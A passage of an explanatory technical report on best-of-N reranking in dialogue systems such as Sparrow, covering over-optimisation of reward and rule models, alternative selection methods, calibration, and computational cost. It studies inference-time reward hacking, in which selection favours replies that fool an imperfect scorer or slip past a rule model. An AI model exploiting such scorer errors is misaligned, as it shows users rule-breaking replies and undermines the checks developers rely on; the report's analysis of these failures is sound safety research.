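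Violations did rise with larger N in some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly in simulation, they rose from 10% at N = 30 to 18% at N = 75. The team picked such examples after seeing the results, and each figure covers only 50 runs, but a repeat with more runs gave a similar rise, from 13% to 20%.

### Softer selection and new weights for the robot

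Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies at N = 75. One of them, soft selection, draws an action at random, favouring those with high scores, instead of always taking the top one. At its best setting, it reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% for the weakly responding arm, from 9.5% to 7.2% for the strongly responding arm, and from 9.8% to 8.2% with noisy positions. The best setting differed each time, so a developer who doesn't know the verifier's errors would struggle to choose one. Choosing the best of several settings after the test also makes these gains look larger than they probably are.

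The other remedy fitted new weights for safety and progress, using saved decisions that the accurate simulator had scored. Compared with soft selection using the original weights, the results were mixed:

| Verifier error | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

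When positions were noisy, the fitted weight on safety was zero, presumably because the predicted violations were so unreliable that ignoring them raised the average score. A dialogue developer who tuned weights for average quality could get the same result with a poor rule model, and the system would then stop checking the rule. For the other two errors, the team fitted the weights on only three tasks, which may explain why those weights made the weakly responding arm worse.

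### What carries over to Sparrow at N = 8

Sparrow has no hard filter, so neither study matches it exactly. Its averaged rule factor lowers the score for one clear breach by only about 12%, so violations that the rule model detects but reranking still selects may be a bigger problem than those the rule model misses. Extra candidates can increase both. A stricter formula would prevent many of the detected violations from being selected, but it would not catch the missed ones.

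The sigmoid in Sparrow's formula doesn't help with missed violations either, because it doesn't change the order of preference scores. If a missed violation and a compliant reply have equal rule scores, the reranker picks the one with the higher preference score.

Sampling only eight candidates limits how often selection can show a violation that the rule model misses. If 1% of the policy's replies to a prompt are such violations, eight independent draws include at least one 7.7% of the time, so selection can show one at most that often. At N = 256, the limit is 92%. Sparrow's candidates are not quite independent, though, and missed violations could cluster among the search-based ones when a web page supports forbidden advice.

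Larger N may have some effect even at N = 8, since Sparrow's policy broke more rules when trained on preference alone. But when Glaese and colleagues compared RL@8 with RL@2 under adversarial probing, reranking eight candidates instead of two did not raise the violation rate. That is the most direct evidence for Sparrow, though the overall rate could miss an increase in medical advice violations if violations of other rules fell.

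A developer could measure the risk without testing a large N on users. People would label a sample of the replies that the rule model scores as compliant, and the developer would check whether violations are more common among the replies with the highest preference scores than in the whole sample. If they are, as with Beaver, adding candidates will select more missed violations. The developer would need to make this comparison separately for each rule, because well-sourced medical advice probably gets high preference scores and insults probably get low ones.

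## Selection methods that limit over-optimisation

The easiest way to limit over-optimisation is to draw fewer candidates, but a small batch is less likely to contain an excellent reply. Several methods are designed to use many candidates without relying entirely on the highest score. Others keep plain best-of-N and estimate the best N.

### Coverage and the best N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close any selection method can get to an ideal policy $\pi^*$ when the scorer makes mistakes. The answer depends on two quantities. One is the scorer's error $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and gold scores over the policy's ordinary replies. The other is coverage, which compares how probable the ideal policy's replies are under the two policies:

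$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If 2% of the policy's replies to a prompt are good and the ideal policy draws only from those, $C$ is 50. Lower values mean better coverage.

No method can guarantee an average gold score closer to the ideal policy's than about $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. For best-of-N, the gap is at most a constant times

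$$\frac{R_{\max}\, C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

where scores run from 0 to $R_{\max}$. The first term covers the risk that the batch contains no good reply, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the cost of over-optimisation. For a given N, the worst case is that all the scorer's errors fall on about one reply in N, because such a reply is rare enough to leave $\varepsilon$ small but common enough to turn up in most batches. Each error can then be as large as $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.08 at N = 64 and a full point at N = 10,000.

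The best N balances the two terms, but the worst-case gap still shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Making the scorer 1,000 times more accurate therefore makes the gap 100 times smaller, while the theoretical limit becomes 1,000 times smaller. The best N also depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which differ between prompts and which a developer rarely knows.

Best-of-N does better under uniform coverage, a stricter condition that limits the largest ratio $\pi^*/\pi$ instead of the average. With a well-chosen N, it then comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result. If replies are either right or wrong and the ideal policy draws from the right ones, uniform and average coverage are the same.

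### Pessimistic rejection sampling

In best-of-N, the same number controls how many replies the system sees and how hard it selects. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a second setting, $\beta$. For a reply with proxy score $r_i$, their method uses the same weight as cPes, $w_i = \max(0, (r_i - \lambda)/\beta)$, and has four steps:

1. Draw N replies and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the weights average 1.
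3. Go through a batch of replies in order, accepting each with probability $w_i/M$, where $M = (R_{\max} - \lambda)/\beta$ is the largest weight any reply could have.
4. Return the first accepted reply. If the batch runs out, return an ordinary draw from the policy.

Suppose four replies score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.4 and the weights are 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. The algorithm accepts the first reply 83% of the time it considers it and the second 50% of the time, and never accepts the other two.

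The maximum weight is never much above $R_{\max}/\beta$, which is 5 here, so even with a million candidates no reply becomes much more than about five times as likely as before. A rare, badly overrated reply therefore stays rare. With the right $\beta$, the method comes within a constant factor of the theoretical limit, and beyond a certain N, extra candidates can lower quality towards a fixed floor but not below it. The right $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, so the developer still has to tune it.

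The team tested small open models on mathematics and chemistry questions, comparing best-of-8,192 with the pessimistic method at its best $\beta$. When the pessimistic method accepted no reply, it fell back on best-of-N. The table shows the relative change in accuracy over a single reply for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scoring models are listed from smallest to largest.

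| Scoring model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Pessimism prevents the damage from the weakest scorer but loses much of the gain from the strongest. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the team tuned $\beta$ but fixed N at a very high value. When they tuned N too, the two methods performed about equally, which they attribute to the tasks having only right and wrong answers. The one test with open-ended requests used 128 questions from AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and was too noisy to show whether the methods differed.

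### Is tuned best-of-N already optimal?

A year later, one of the same researchers helped reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that with a well-chosen N it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two results don't contradict each other because they measure different things:

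| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Average gold score | Win rate against a single reply |
| Scorer's error | Average squared error | Share of reply pairs in the wrong order |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Can fall well short of the limit | Reaches the limit, up to a logarithm |
| Best-of-N with N too large | Gets worse | Gets worse |

The case against best-of-N relies on rare replies with large scoring errors. Such replies can change an average a lot but barely affect a win rate. If 99 selected replies are each 1 point better than an ordinary reply and the hundredth is 200 points worse, the win rate is 99%, but the average change is about −1 point.

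Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is a more natural measure for dialogue than squared error, since developers train and test preference models on comparisons and never observe a true numerical score. Doubling every proxy score also changes the squared error, even though the same reply wins. However, win rate is a poor measure of rule-breaking because it ignores severity. A system can have an excellent win rate and still, on rare occasions, give dangerous advice.

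The proof follows the same two risks. Best-of-N makes any reply at most N times as likely as before, so if the scorer puts a share $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ of ordinary pairs in the wrong order, selection can multiply the effect of those mistakes by N at most. The full bound on the loss in win rate is a constant times

$$N \varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_M, \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}$$

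where $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the share of the ideal policy's probability that would be lost if no reply could be more than M times as likely as under the original policy. A matching lower bound shows that no other method can do much better in the worst case.

These bounds describe how errors grow but predict little about a system like Sparrow. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the scorer would have to misorder fewer than about 4% of pairs for the bound at N = 8 to fall below 1, and a bound above 1 does not limit a win rate. Llama 2's helpfulness model misordered 19% of pairs in which people saw a significant difference.

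Because a large N still does harm, Sriraman and Block also propose a simpler variant than rejection sampling, which draws N replies, keeps the top $1/M$ by score, and returns one of those at random. With N = 64 and M = 8, the system picks at random from the top eight. As in best-of-eight, no reply becomes more than eight times as likely as it was before selection. With a perfect scorer, the pick beats a fresh reply 93% of the time, compared with 89% for best-of-eight, but the method requires eight times as many replies. The developer must still choose M, and the researchers expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where N is easy to tune.

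### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws one of the N candidates at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its score:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favours higher-scoring candidates. At zero, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the savings example, where the preference scores are +1.0 for A, +0.2 for B and −0.5 for C, their chances of being chosen at $\lambda = 1$ are 60%, 27% and 13%. At $\lambda = 5$, A is chosen 98% of the time.

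With many candidates, soft best-of-N approximates the policy that maximises average proxy score minus a KL penalty. This policy is also the usual target of reinforcement learning. But the exponential can make a few replies enormously more likely. Huang and colleagues note that sampling exactly from this policy by rejection can take about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ replies, where $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. If $R_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, rejection sampling can take about 22,000 replies, whereas their own method needs a small multiple of 10.

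Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose another approximation, Best-of-Poisson. It runs best-of-N but draws a new N each time, equal to 1 plus a Poisson random number with mean $\mu$. After converting proxy scores to percentiles, they found that it comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal trade-off between score and divergence. It has one setting instead of two, but the number of replies and therefore the waiting time vary from message to message.

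### HedgeTune: calibrating against true scores

Both methods still need the right setting. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as selection gets stronger, the average gold score under best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the best setting is at its single peak.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a sample of replies that have both proxy and gold scores. It first replaces each proxy score with its percentile $u$ and records how gold quality $g(u)$ varies with it. The density of the winner's percentile under best-of-N is $N u^{N-1}$, so the algorithm can calculate the average quality for any N and solve for the point where its slope is zero:

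$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

Suppose, as an invented case, that $g(u) = u - \frac{1}{2}u^{50}$. Quality rises with the proxy score up to about the 94th percentile and then drops to 0.5 at the very top. The average quality of the winner is

$$\frac{N}{N+1} - \frac{N}{2(N+50)}$$

and setting the slope to zero gives $N + 50 = 5(N + 1)$, or N = 11.25. Rounded to 11, this gives an average quality of 0.83. Eight candidates reach 0.82, while 64 reach only 0.70 and 1,000 fall to 0.52, barely above the 0.49 of a single reply.

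For soft best-of-N, the algorithm fixes N and looks for the $\lambda$ at which gold quality and proxy percentile have zero covariance among the selected replies. At that point, higher proxy scores are no longer associated with better quality, so favouring them more strongly would not help.

Two experiments compared soft best-of-N with ordinary best-of-N. The first used 60,000 replies to one prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and gold scores among the replies with the highest proxy scores. Even when only the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-N with the best $\lambda$ scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N once there were around 50 or more candidates. The second experiment used small proxies, with 44 million parameters, trained on comparisons labelled by a gold model, and drew from 12,600 replies for each of 800 prompts. Where ordinary best-of-N peaked and fell, tuned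 soft best-of-N stayed at the peak value as N grew. Some proxies were so poor that any selection made the results worse, and for these the best $\lambda$ was zero.

Softening can't help when N is below the peak, where ordinary best-of-N is the best choice. The calibration also finds a single setting for the average prompt, and a developer would presumably have to recalibrate whenever the policy or scorer changes.

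### Caution: penalising unfamiliar replies

The methods so far use only the score itself, so they hold back excellent replies as much as overrated ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead tries to detect replies on which the scorer is unreliable. The method, called caution, trains a small second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary replies. On an unfamiliar reply, the network's predictions should be less accurate, so its squared error $\alpha(x, y)$ serves as a warning. The system then picks the candidate with the highest value of

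$$r(x, y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x, y)$$

Training needs prompts and sampled replies but no human labels. The extra computation at inference is similar to that of running the reward model.

The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate up to 512 candidates and OASST to score them. The second network trained only on GSM8K replies, so the other two test sets, one of harder mathematics and one of varied reasoning tasks, differed more from its training data. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

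| Ranking by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution reduced the fall on all three sets and raised the peak. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward score and picking the most familiar reply worked best, which suggests the reward model was nearly useless there. Part of the benefit of caution may come from format. In one printed example, the reply that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required answer line, and caution ranked it 996th.

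The choice of features mattered. Peak accuracy didn't improve when the second network learned to reproduce the features of a random network instead of those of the reward model. A network that reproduced the features more accurately made selection slightly worse, apparently because it also reproduced them well for unfamiliar replies.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models. The system can rank candidates by their average score, by their lowest score, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. For example, if three models give one candidate scores of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.4, and another 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, the first has the higher average (1.3 against 1.0) because a single model overrates it, but ranking by lowest score selects the second (0.9 against 0.4).

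Ensembles reduce only the errors that the models don't share. If every model has learned to overrate long answers, their average score will overrate them too. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and each model's error has a shared part and a private part, each with a variance of 0.5, all independent and normally distributed. With one model, the top-scoring reply of eight is on average 1.01 standard deviations better than the mean. Averaging five models raises this to 1.13, and infinitely many would raise it only to 1.16, compared with 1.42 for a perfect scorer.

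Coste and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles of reward models help against over-optimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it, as one would expect if the models share some errors.

### BoN-DR: estimating the value of each N from logged replies

HedgeTune needs a gold score for every reply in its sample. A company with a running chatbot usually has only the one reply the user saw for each message, and perhaps one rating. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the value of best-of-N from such logs, even through an interface that doesn't provide token probabilities.

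The method relies on the fact that best-of-N changes a reply's probability by an amount that depends only on its rank. For each logged message, the developer draws M more replies from the same policy and scores them. If L of them score below the logged reply and there are no ties, the logged reply gets the weight

$$w = N\,\frac{\binom{L}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N-1}}$$

The logged reply's weight is N times the fraction of possible groups of N − 1 extra replies in which it outscores every member. With N = 8 and M = 100 extra replies, a logged reply that outscores 90 of them gets a weight of 3.7, and one that outscores 50 gets 0.05. The same extra replies can be used to compute the weight for any N up to M + 1.

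Averaging the weighted ratings already gives an unbiased estimate, but a noisy one. To reduce the noise, BoN-DR (the "DR" stands for doubly robust) adds a model $\hat\mu$ that predicts ratings. Each message contributes

$$\hat v_N + w\,(y - \hat\mu)$$

where $\hat v_N$ is the predicted rating of the best-of-N winner, $y$ is the actual rating of the logged reply and $\hat\mu$ is its predicted rating. Suppose $\hat v_N$ is 0.8, and the logged reply with a weight of 3.7 has a predicted rating of 0.7 but an actual rating of 0. That message contributes about −1.8. Single contributions can be wild, but their average is correct even if the prediction model is biased.

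In a synthetic test with 4,096 logged replies, each rated 0 or 1, the deliberately flawed prediction model alone had an error of 0.05 at N = 8 and 0.37 at N = 256. BoN-DR was nearly unbiased at both values of N, but its 95% confidence interval grew from 0.05 to 0.46 wide, almost half the rating scale, because logs of single replies contain few of the extreme replies that a large N selects.

Schweisthal and colleagues offer two rules for choosing N. Value Maximization picks the N with the highest estimated value. Safe Improvement calculates a lower confidence limit on each N's gain over a single reply, adjusted for the number of options compared. It picks the N with the highest limit, or N = 1 if no limit is positive. With enough data, the chosen N should then have about a 95% chance, or another level set by the developer, of doing at least as well as a single reply. On GSM8K, with the small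 model Qwen3.5-4B and the weak OASST scorer, always using 256 candidates often gave lower accuracy than a single reply. Both rules did much better, and Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices than Value Maximization.

### Using these methods with preference and rule scores

These experiments ranked replies by a single quality score. Only the tests of cPes combined such weights with a safety filter, so most of what follows is inference.

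Randomised selection can show users a reply that the rule model has flagged as a violation. In the savings example, multiplying preference by safety gives A, B and C scores of 0.04, 0.54 and 0.38. Best-of-N always picks B, but soft best-of-N with $\lambda = 5$ shows the forbidden advice in A about 5% of the time. The pessimistic weights with $\beta = 0.2$ give A zero probability because its score is below the threshold. A developer who wants soft selection should therefore remove detected violations first and randomise only among the rest. Soft selection also can't fix Sparrow's own formula, which ranks A first.

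Calibration would need true labels for both quality and rule-breaking. HedgeTune or BoN-DR could then estimate how each varies with N, since the outcome $y$ can also record whether a reply broke a rule. The developer would choose the N with the best quality among those with an acceptable violation rate, ideally for each rule separately. This would take a lot of data. Even at N = 8, the interval in the synthetic test was 5 points wide, too wide to distinguish a violation rate of 8% from one of 10%. BoN-DR also assumes that logged replies are single draws, but Sparrow's logs would contain the winners of batches of eight, so some users would have to receive unselected replies.

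Caution would need one familiarity network for the preference model and another for the rule model. An unfamiliar reply would lose preference points, and the system would treat its rule scores as less certain. This might catch strange replies that the rule model misses, but probably not well-sourced medical advice, which looks like many good answers. Hostile messages could make every candidate reply unfamiliar. Penalising the candidates equally would leave their preference ranking unchanged, but a fixed safety threshold might then reject them all.

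An ensemble of rule models could score each reply by the lowest compliance score any model gives it. If three models each miss 10% of violations independently, all three miss only 0.1%, but if they miss the same ones, the rate stays at 10%. Using the lowest score also increases false alarms, since three independent models that each wrongly flag 5% of compliant replies would together flag 14%. Sparrow's scorers were all fine-tuned from Chinchilla, so the models in an ensemble built the same way would probably share many mistakes. Models fine-tuned from different base models, or trained on different raters' labels, should help more.

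## What selection costs and how to reduce it

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so the computation for one best-of-N reply is about

$$C = 2P_\pi\,(T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{search}} + N\,T_{\text{reply}}) + 2N\,\big(P_{\text{pref}}\,T_{\text{pref}} + P_{\text{rule}}\,(T_{\text{prefix}} + n\,T_{\text{rule}})\big)$$

Here $P_\pi$, $P_{\text{pref}}$ and $P_{\text{rule}}$ are the parameter counts of the policy, the preference model and the rule model. The policy processes $T_{\text{read}}$ tokens of prompts and dialogue and $T_{\text{search}}$ tokens of queries and search results, and generates $T_{\text{reply}}$ tokens per candidate. For each candidate, the preference model processes $T_{\text{pref}}$ tokens, while the rule model processes a shared text of $T_{\text{prefix}}$ tokens and then $T_{\text{rule}}$ more for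 each of $n$ rules. The formula omits the search engine's computation and the computation of attention over earlier tokens, which is small for short texts.

### The cost of one Sparrow reply

Each of Sparrow's three models has 70 billion parameters, so each token takes about 140 billion operations. The prompts that Glaese and colleagues print come to roughly 800 tokens for direct replies and 1,200 for search-based ones. A rule averages about 25 tokens, including the few words after it, and the rest of the rule model's template adds about 40. Suppose that the dialogue so far has 300 tokens, a query 10, a search result 150 and a reply 50. Sparrow@8 then needs the following:

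| Step | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reads both prompts, each with the dialogue | 2,600 | 18% |
| Policy writes two queries and reads four search results | 620 | 4% |
| Policy writes eight replies | 400 | 3% |
| Preference model scores eight replies | 3,440 | 23% |
| Rule model scores eight replies on 23 rules | 7,720 | 52% |
| Total | 14,780 | 100% |

The total is about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, 13 times as many as for a single direct reply with no scoring. Scoring accounts for three-quarters of the total and writing the replies for almost none, so smaller scorers would save the most computation. GopherCite's preference model had one-fortieth as many parameters as its policy. If Sparrow's scorers had 7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, the total would fall by 68%, but smaller preference models are easier to over-optimise.

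### Computation and waiting time

The 400 generated tokens are a small part of the total in the table, but they account for much of the waiting time, because a model can read a whole prompt in one pass while it has to write a reply one token at a time. It can, however, write the eight replies in parallel. When a processor generates only a few replies, it spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory, and one load can serve every reply in the batch. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that N therefore has little effect on waiting time until the batch no longer fits on one processor. In their tests with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, an 80 GB graphics processor (GPU) could hold 120 candidates.

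The user sees nothing until the system has scored the last candidate. Ordinary chatbots avoid most of this wait by showing each word as the model writes it. Suppose generating a token takes 20 milliseconds, a web search 0.5 seconds, and scoring 0.2 seconds. If Sparrow's longest search-based candidate has 80 tokens, the first word appears after 2.5 seconds: 0.2 to write the query, 0.5 to search, 1.6 to write the reply, and 0.2 to score it. A single reply without a search could start to appear almost at once. A larger N also lengthens the wait slightly, because the longest of 16 replies tends to be longer than the longest of eight.

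### What Sparrow's models share

The team fine-tuned only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers in each of the three models. The system can therefore store one copy of the bottom 64 layers and three versions of the top 16, for a total of 112 layers instead of 240. At two bytes per parameter, that takes about 196 GB instead of 420 GB.

Sharing layers saves memory but not necessarily computation. A layer's output for a token depends on all the text before that token. The policy receives the dialogue after an 800-token prompt, and the rule model receives it inside its own template, so even identical layers produce different outputs and must run again for each model. Glaese and colleagues claim only that sharing reduces memory use.

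Their other saving does reduce computation. The rule model's template puts the dialogue first and the rule near the end, so the text before the rule is the same for all 23 rules. The model processes that text once per candidate and then continues separately for each rule. With the token counts above, this takes 965 tokens per candidate instead of 9,545, and a 24th rule would add 25 tokens instead of 415. Without this reuse, rule scoring alone would take about 76,000 tokens per turn, five times the current total.

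The same idea would work across candidates. All eight follow the same dialogue, so each scorer could process it once and reuse the result, which would cut the total by about 30%.

Sparrow's ranking formula also allows the system to skip some rule checks without changing which reply wins. A candidate's combined score is its preference factor times a rule factor of at most 1, so it can't exceed the preference factor. The system could check candidates in order of preference and stop once no remaining candidate has a preference factor above the best combined score so far. In the savings example, candidate A has a combined score of 0.63, and B and C have preference factors of 0.55 and 0.38, so neither B nor C could win and the system could skip their rule checks. If it had to check only two of eight candidates on average, the total would fall by 39%, but the wait would be slightly longer when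 it checks them one after another.

### Linear cost, shrinking gain

Reading the prompts takes a fixed amount of computation, and each extra candidate adds about 1,500 tokens. Each doubling of N also improves quality less than the last, so even with a perfect scorer, a unit of quality takes 28 times as much computation between 32 and 64 candidates as between two and four. An imperfect scorer makes the gains smaller, but each candidate still takes the same computation. At some point, the money is better spent on a larger policy than on more candidates, and WebGPT's developers chose N by making this comparison.

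### Dropping weak candidates early

The opening of a reply often shows how good the rest will be. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a user asks how to hack into a bank account. One reply opens by telling the user never to do this, and it scores 2.92 at that point and 8.19 when complete. Another starts to explain how hackers work, and it scores −1.88 at that point and −0.50 when complete. Because the second reply is already far behind after its opening, generating the rest of it wastes computation.

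Their method, speculative rejection, also makes use of idle memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished reply, so a batch that will fill the memory at the end leaves most of it empty at the beginning. The method works as follows:

1. Start far more replies than the processor could finish, for instance 5,000.
2. When memory is nearly full, score the unfinished replies with the reward model.
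3. Drop a fixed share of them, such as the lower-scoring half, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat until the remaining replies are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

With Llama-3-8B as the policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, this method reached a reward on one GPU that ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match in a similar time. Part of that gap may come from the software, since the team wrote an efficient implementation of its own method but ran best-of-N with a standard library function.

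The team also asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the selected replies with those from best-of-120. The table gives win rates after a correction for length.

| Policy | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 78% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54% | 59% |

The 20-point lead for Llama-3-8B is puzzling, because speculative rejection is meant to approximate best-of-N with a large N, not to beat it. Perhaps requiring a good opening filters out some replies that the reward model would overrate once complete. The last row is more relevant to chatbots because it covers a model already trained to follow instructions. That model gained much less from either method, and it tends to write shorter replies, which leaves fewer chances to drop one before it is complete.

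How early a score becomes useful depends on the length of the text. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, use a simple model in which a reply's score is the sum of independent contributions from its $L$ tokens, all with the same variance. The score after $\tau$ tokens then has a correlation with the final score of

$$\rho = \sqrt{\tau / L}$$

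A partial score thus needs 64% of the text to reach a correlation of 0.8 with the full score. Early rejection, which drops candidates with low partial scores, was tested on mathematics problems, where a scorer judges each step of a solution and the search continues from the best steps. Partial scores correlated above 0.78 with the full-step score after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. Early rejection reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without lowering accuracy.

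Sparrow would gain nothing from early rejection. Dropping four of its eight replies halfway would save 100 tokens of writing but add about 11,000 tokens of scoring. Early rejection makes sense when replies are long, scorers are small and N is in the hundreds. The surviving replies still need a full check against the rules, because a reply can start harmlessly and recommend a particular fund in its last sentence.

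### Stopping when another draw is not worth its cost

Another way to save is to draw candidates one at a time and stop when the best so far is good enough. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as a version of Pandora's box, a classic problem in economics. Each box contains a random prize and costs $c$ to open, and the player keeps the best prize found. If all boxes have the same known distribution of prizes $v$, the best strategy is to stop once the best prize reaches the threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

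$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v - \tau,\, 0)\big] = c$$

At that point, the expected improvement from opening one more box exactly equals its cost.

For example, suppose that scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and that the penalty for each candidate is 0.125 points. The left-hand side is then $e^{-\tau}$, and the threshold is $\log 8$, or 2.08. One candidate in eight exceeds it, so the system draws eight on average, and the expected score of the selected reply is 3.08. Always drawing eight gives 2.72, and a fixed N would have to be about 12 to match the stopping rule. The rule uses a third fewer candidates on average because it stops as soon as one exceeds the threshold and otherwise keeps drawing.

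A real system doesn't know the distribution, and preference scores have no common scale across prompts. Kalayci and colleagues deal with the scale by estimating $\kappa$, the 99th percentile of the scores for the current prompt, and converting each score $v$ into an estimated chance that a user would accept the reply:

$$\min\left\{\frac{2e^v}{e^v + e^\kappa},\ 1\right\}$$

A reply at the 99th percentile or above gets 1, and a reply one point below it gets 0.54. After a minimum number of draws, the algorithm fits a curve to the scores above the median and uses it to estimate $\kappa$ and the stopping threshold. It sets the threshold high while it has drawn few candidates, so that it doesn't stop too soon.

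The team tested the stopping rule on 200 prompts with four policies of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. It needed 15% to 35% fewer candidates than best-of-N to reach the same acceptance rate, and the reduction was largest when the target was strict. When both methods averaged the same number of candidates, the stopping rule's pick scored higher in more than 54% of comparisons for most cost settings, with each tie counted as half a win.

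These savings increase waiting time. Eight candidates drawn in parallel take about as long as one, whereas six drawn in sequence take six times as long. Drawing in small groups would be a compromise. The method also helps less at Sparrow's N of 8, because it needs several draws just to estimate the distribution.

The benchmark also creates a safety problem because it is relative to the prompt. If every reply to a hostile message breaks a rule, the algorithm still treats the best of them as acceptable. A system with a rule model would need a separate, fixed compliance requirement and a limit on the number of draws.

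### Training the policy to imitate the winner

Distillation removes almost all the extra computation that selection requires. Developers train the policy to write, in one attempt, the kind of reply that best-of-N would have selected. With the token counts above, a direct reply from a distilled Sparrow would take 1,150 tokens instead of 14,780.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, start from the factor $N u^{N-1}$ by which best-of-N multiplies a reply's probability, where $u$ is the share of replies that score lower. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal factor is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. The two match when

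$$r = \log u, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

Best-of-N is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on a reply's rank. The logarithm makes this reward much more sensitive to differences among bad replies than among good ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to the reward, while going from the 90th to the 99th adds only 0.1. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make the method harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning.

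Imitating best-of-64 directly would require 64 replies for every training example. The practical version, J-BOND, avoids this by repeatedly imitating best-of-2, since choosing the better of two best-of-2 replies is the same as choosing the best of four. After six ideal rounds, the policy would match best-of-64. For each training prompt, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Draw two replies from an "anchor", a copy of the policy that changes slowly, and one from the policy itself.
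2. Train the policy to make the better of the two anchor replies more likely.
3. If the policy's own reply scores below both anchor replies, give it a reward of −log 16. Otherwise, give it zero.
4. Move the anchor's weights slightly towards the policy's.

The value −log 16 is chosen so that a reply of median quality receives its ideal reward on average. Such a reply loses to both anchor replies a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −¼ log 16, which equals the ideal value of log ½.

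On Google's Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning did with any of four penalty weights. Because the comparison was with reinforcement learning, it doesn't show how much of the quality of live best-of-N the distilled policy keeps. Google then used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues describe BonBon, a method from the same year, as combining fine-tuning on the best replies in each batch with training on pairs of the best and worst.

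The training can take little computation compared with what it saves. If Sparrow's developers used J-BOND, they would generate and score three replies for each training prompt and then update the weights, which takes roughly as much computation as one best-of-eight reply. A service would save as much computation as the training used after answering about as many messages as there were training prompts.

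### What distillation gives up

A developer who changes a scorer can use it for reranking straight away. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that methods which train the policy need retraining whenever preferences change, whereas best-of-N needs only a new reward model. Changing Sparrow's rules can take even less work, because the rule model reads each rule as text. The developers could delete one line to allow financial advice, or add one to forbid something new, though they would have to check that the rule model understands a rule absent from its training data.

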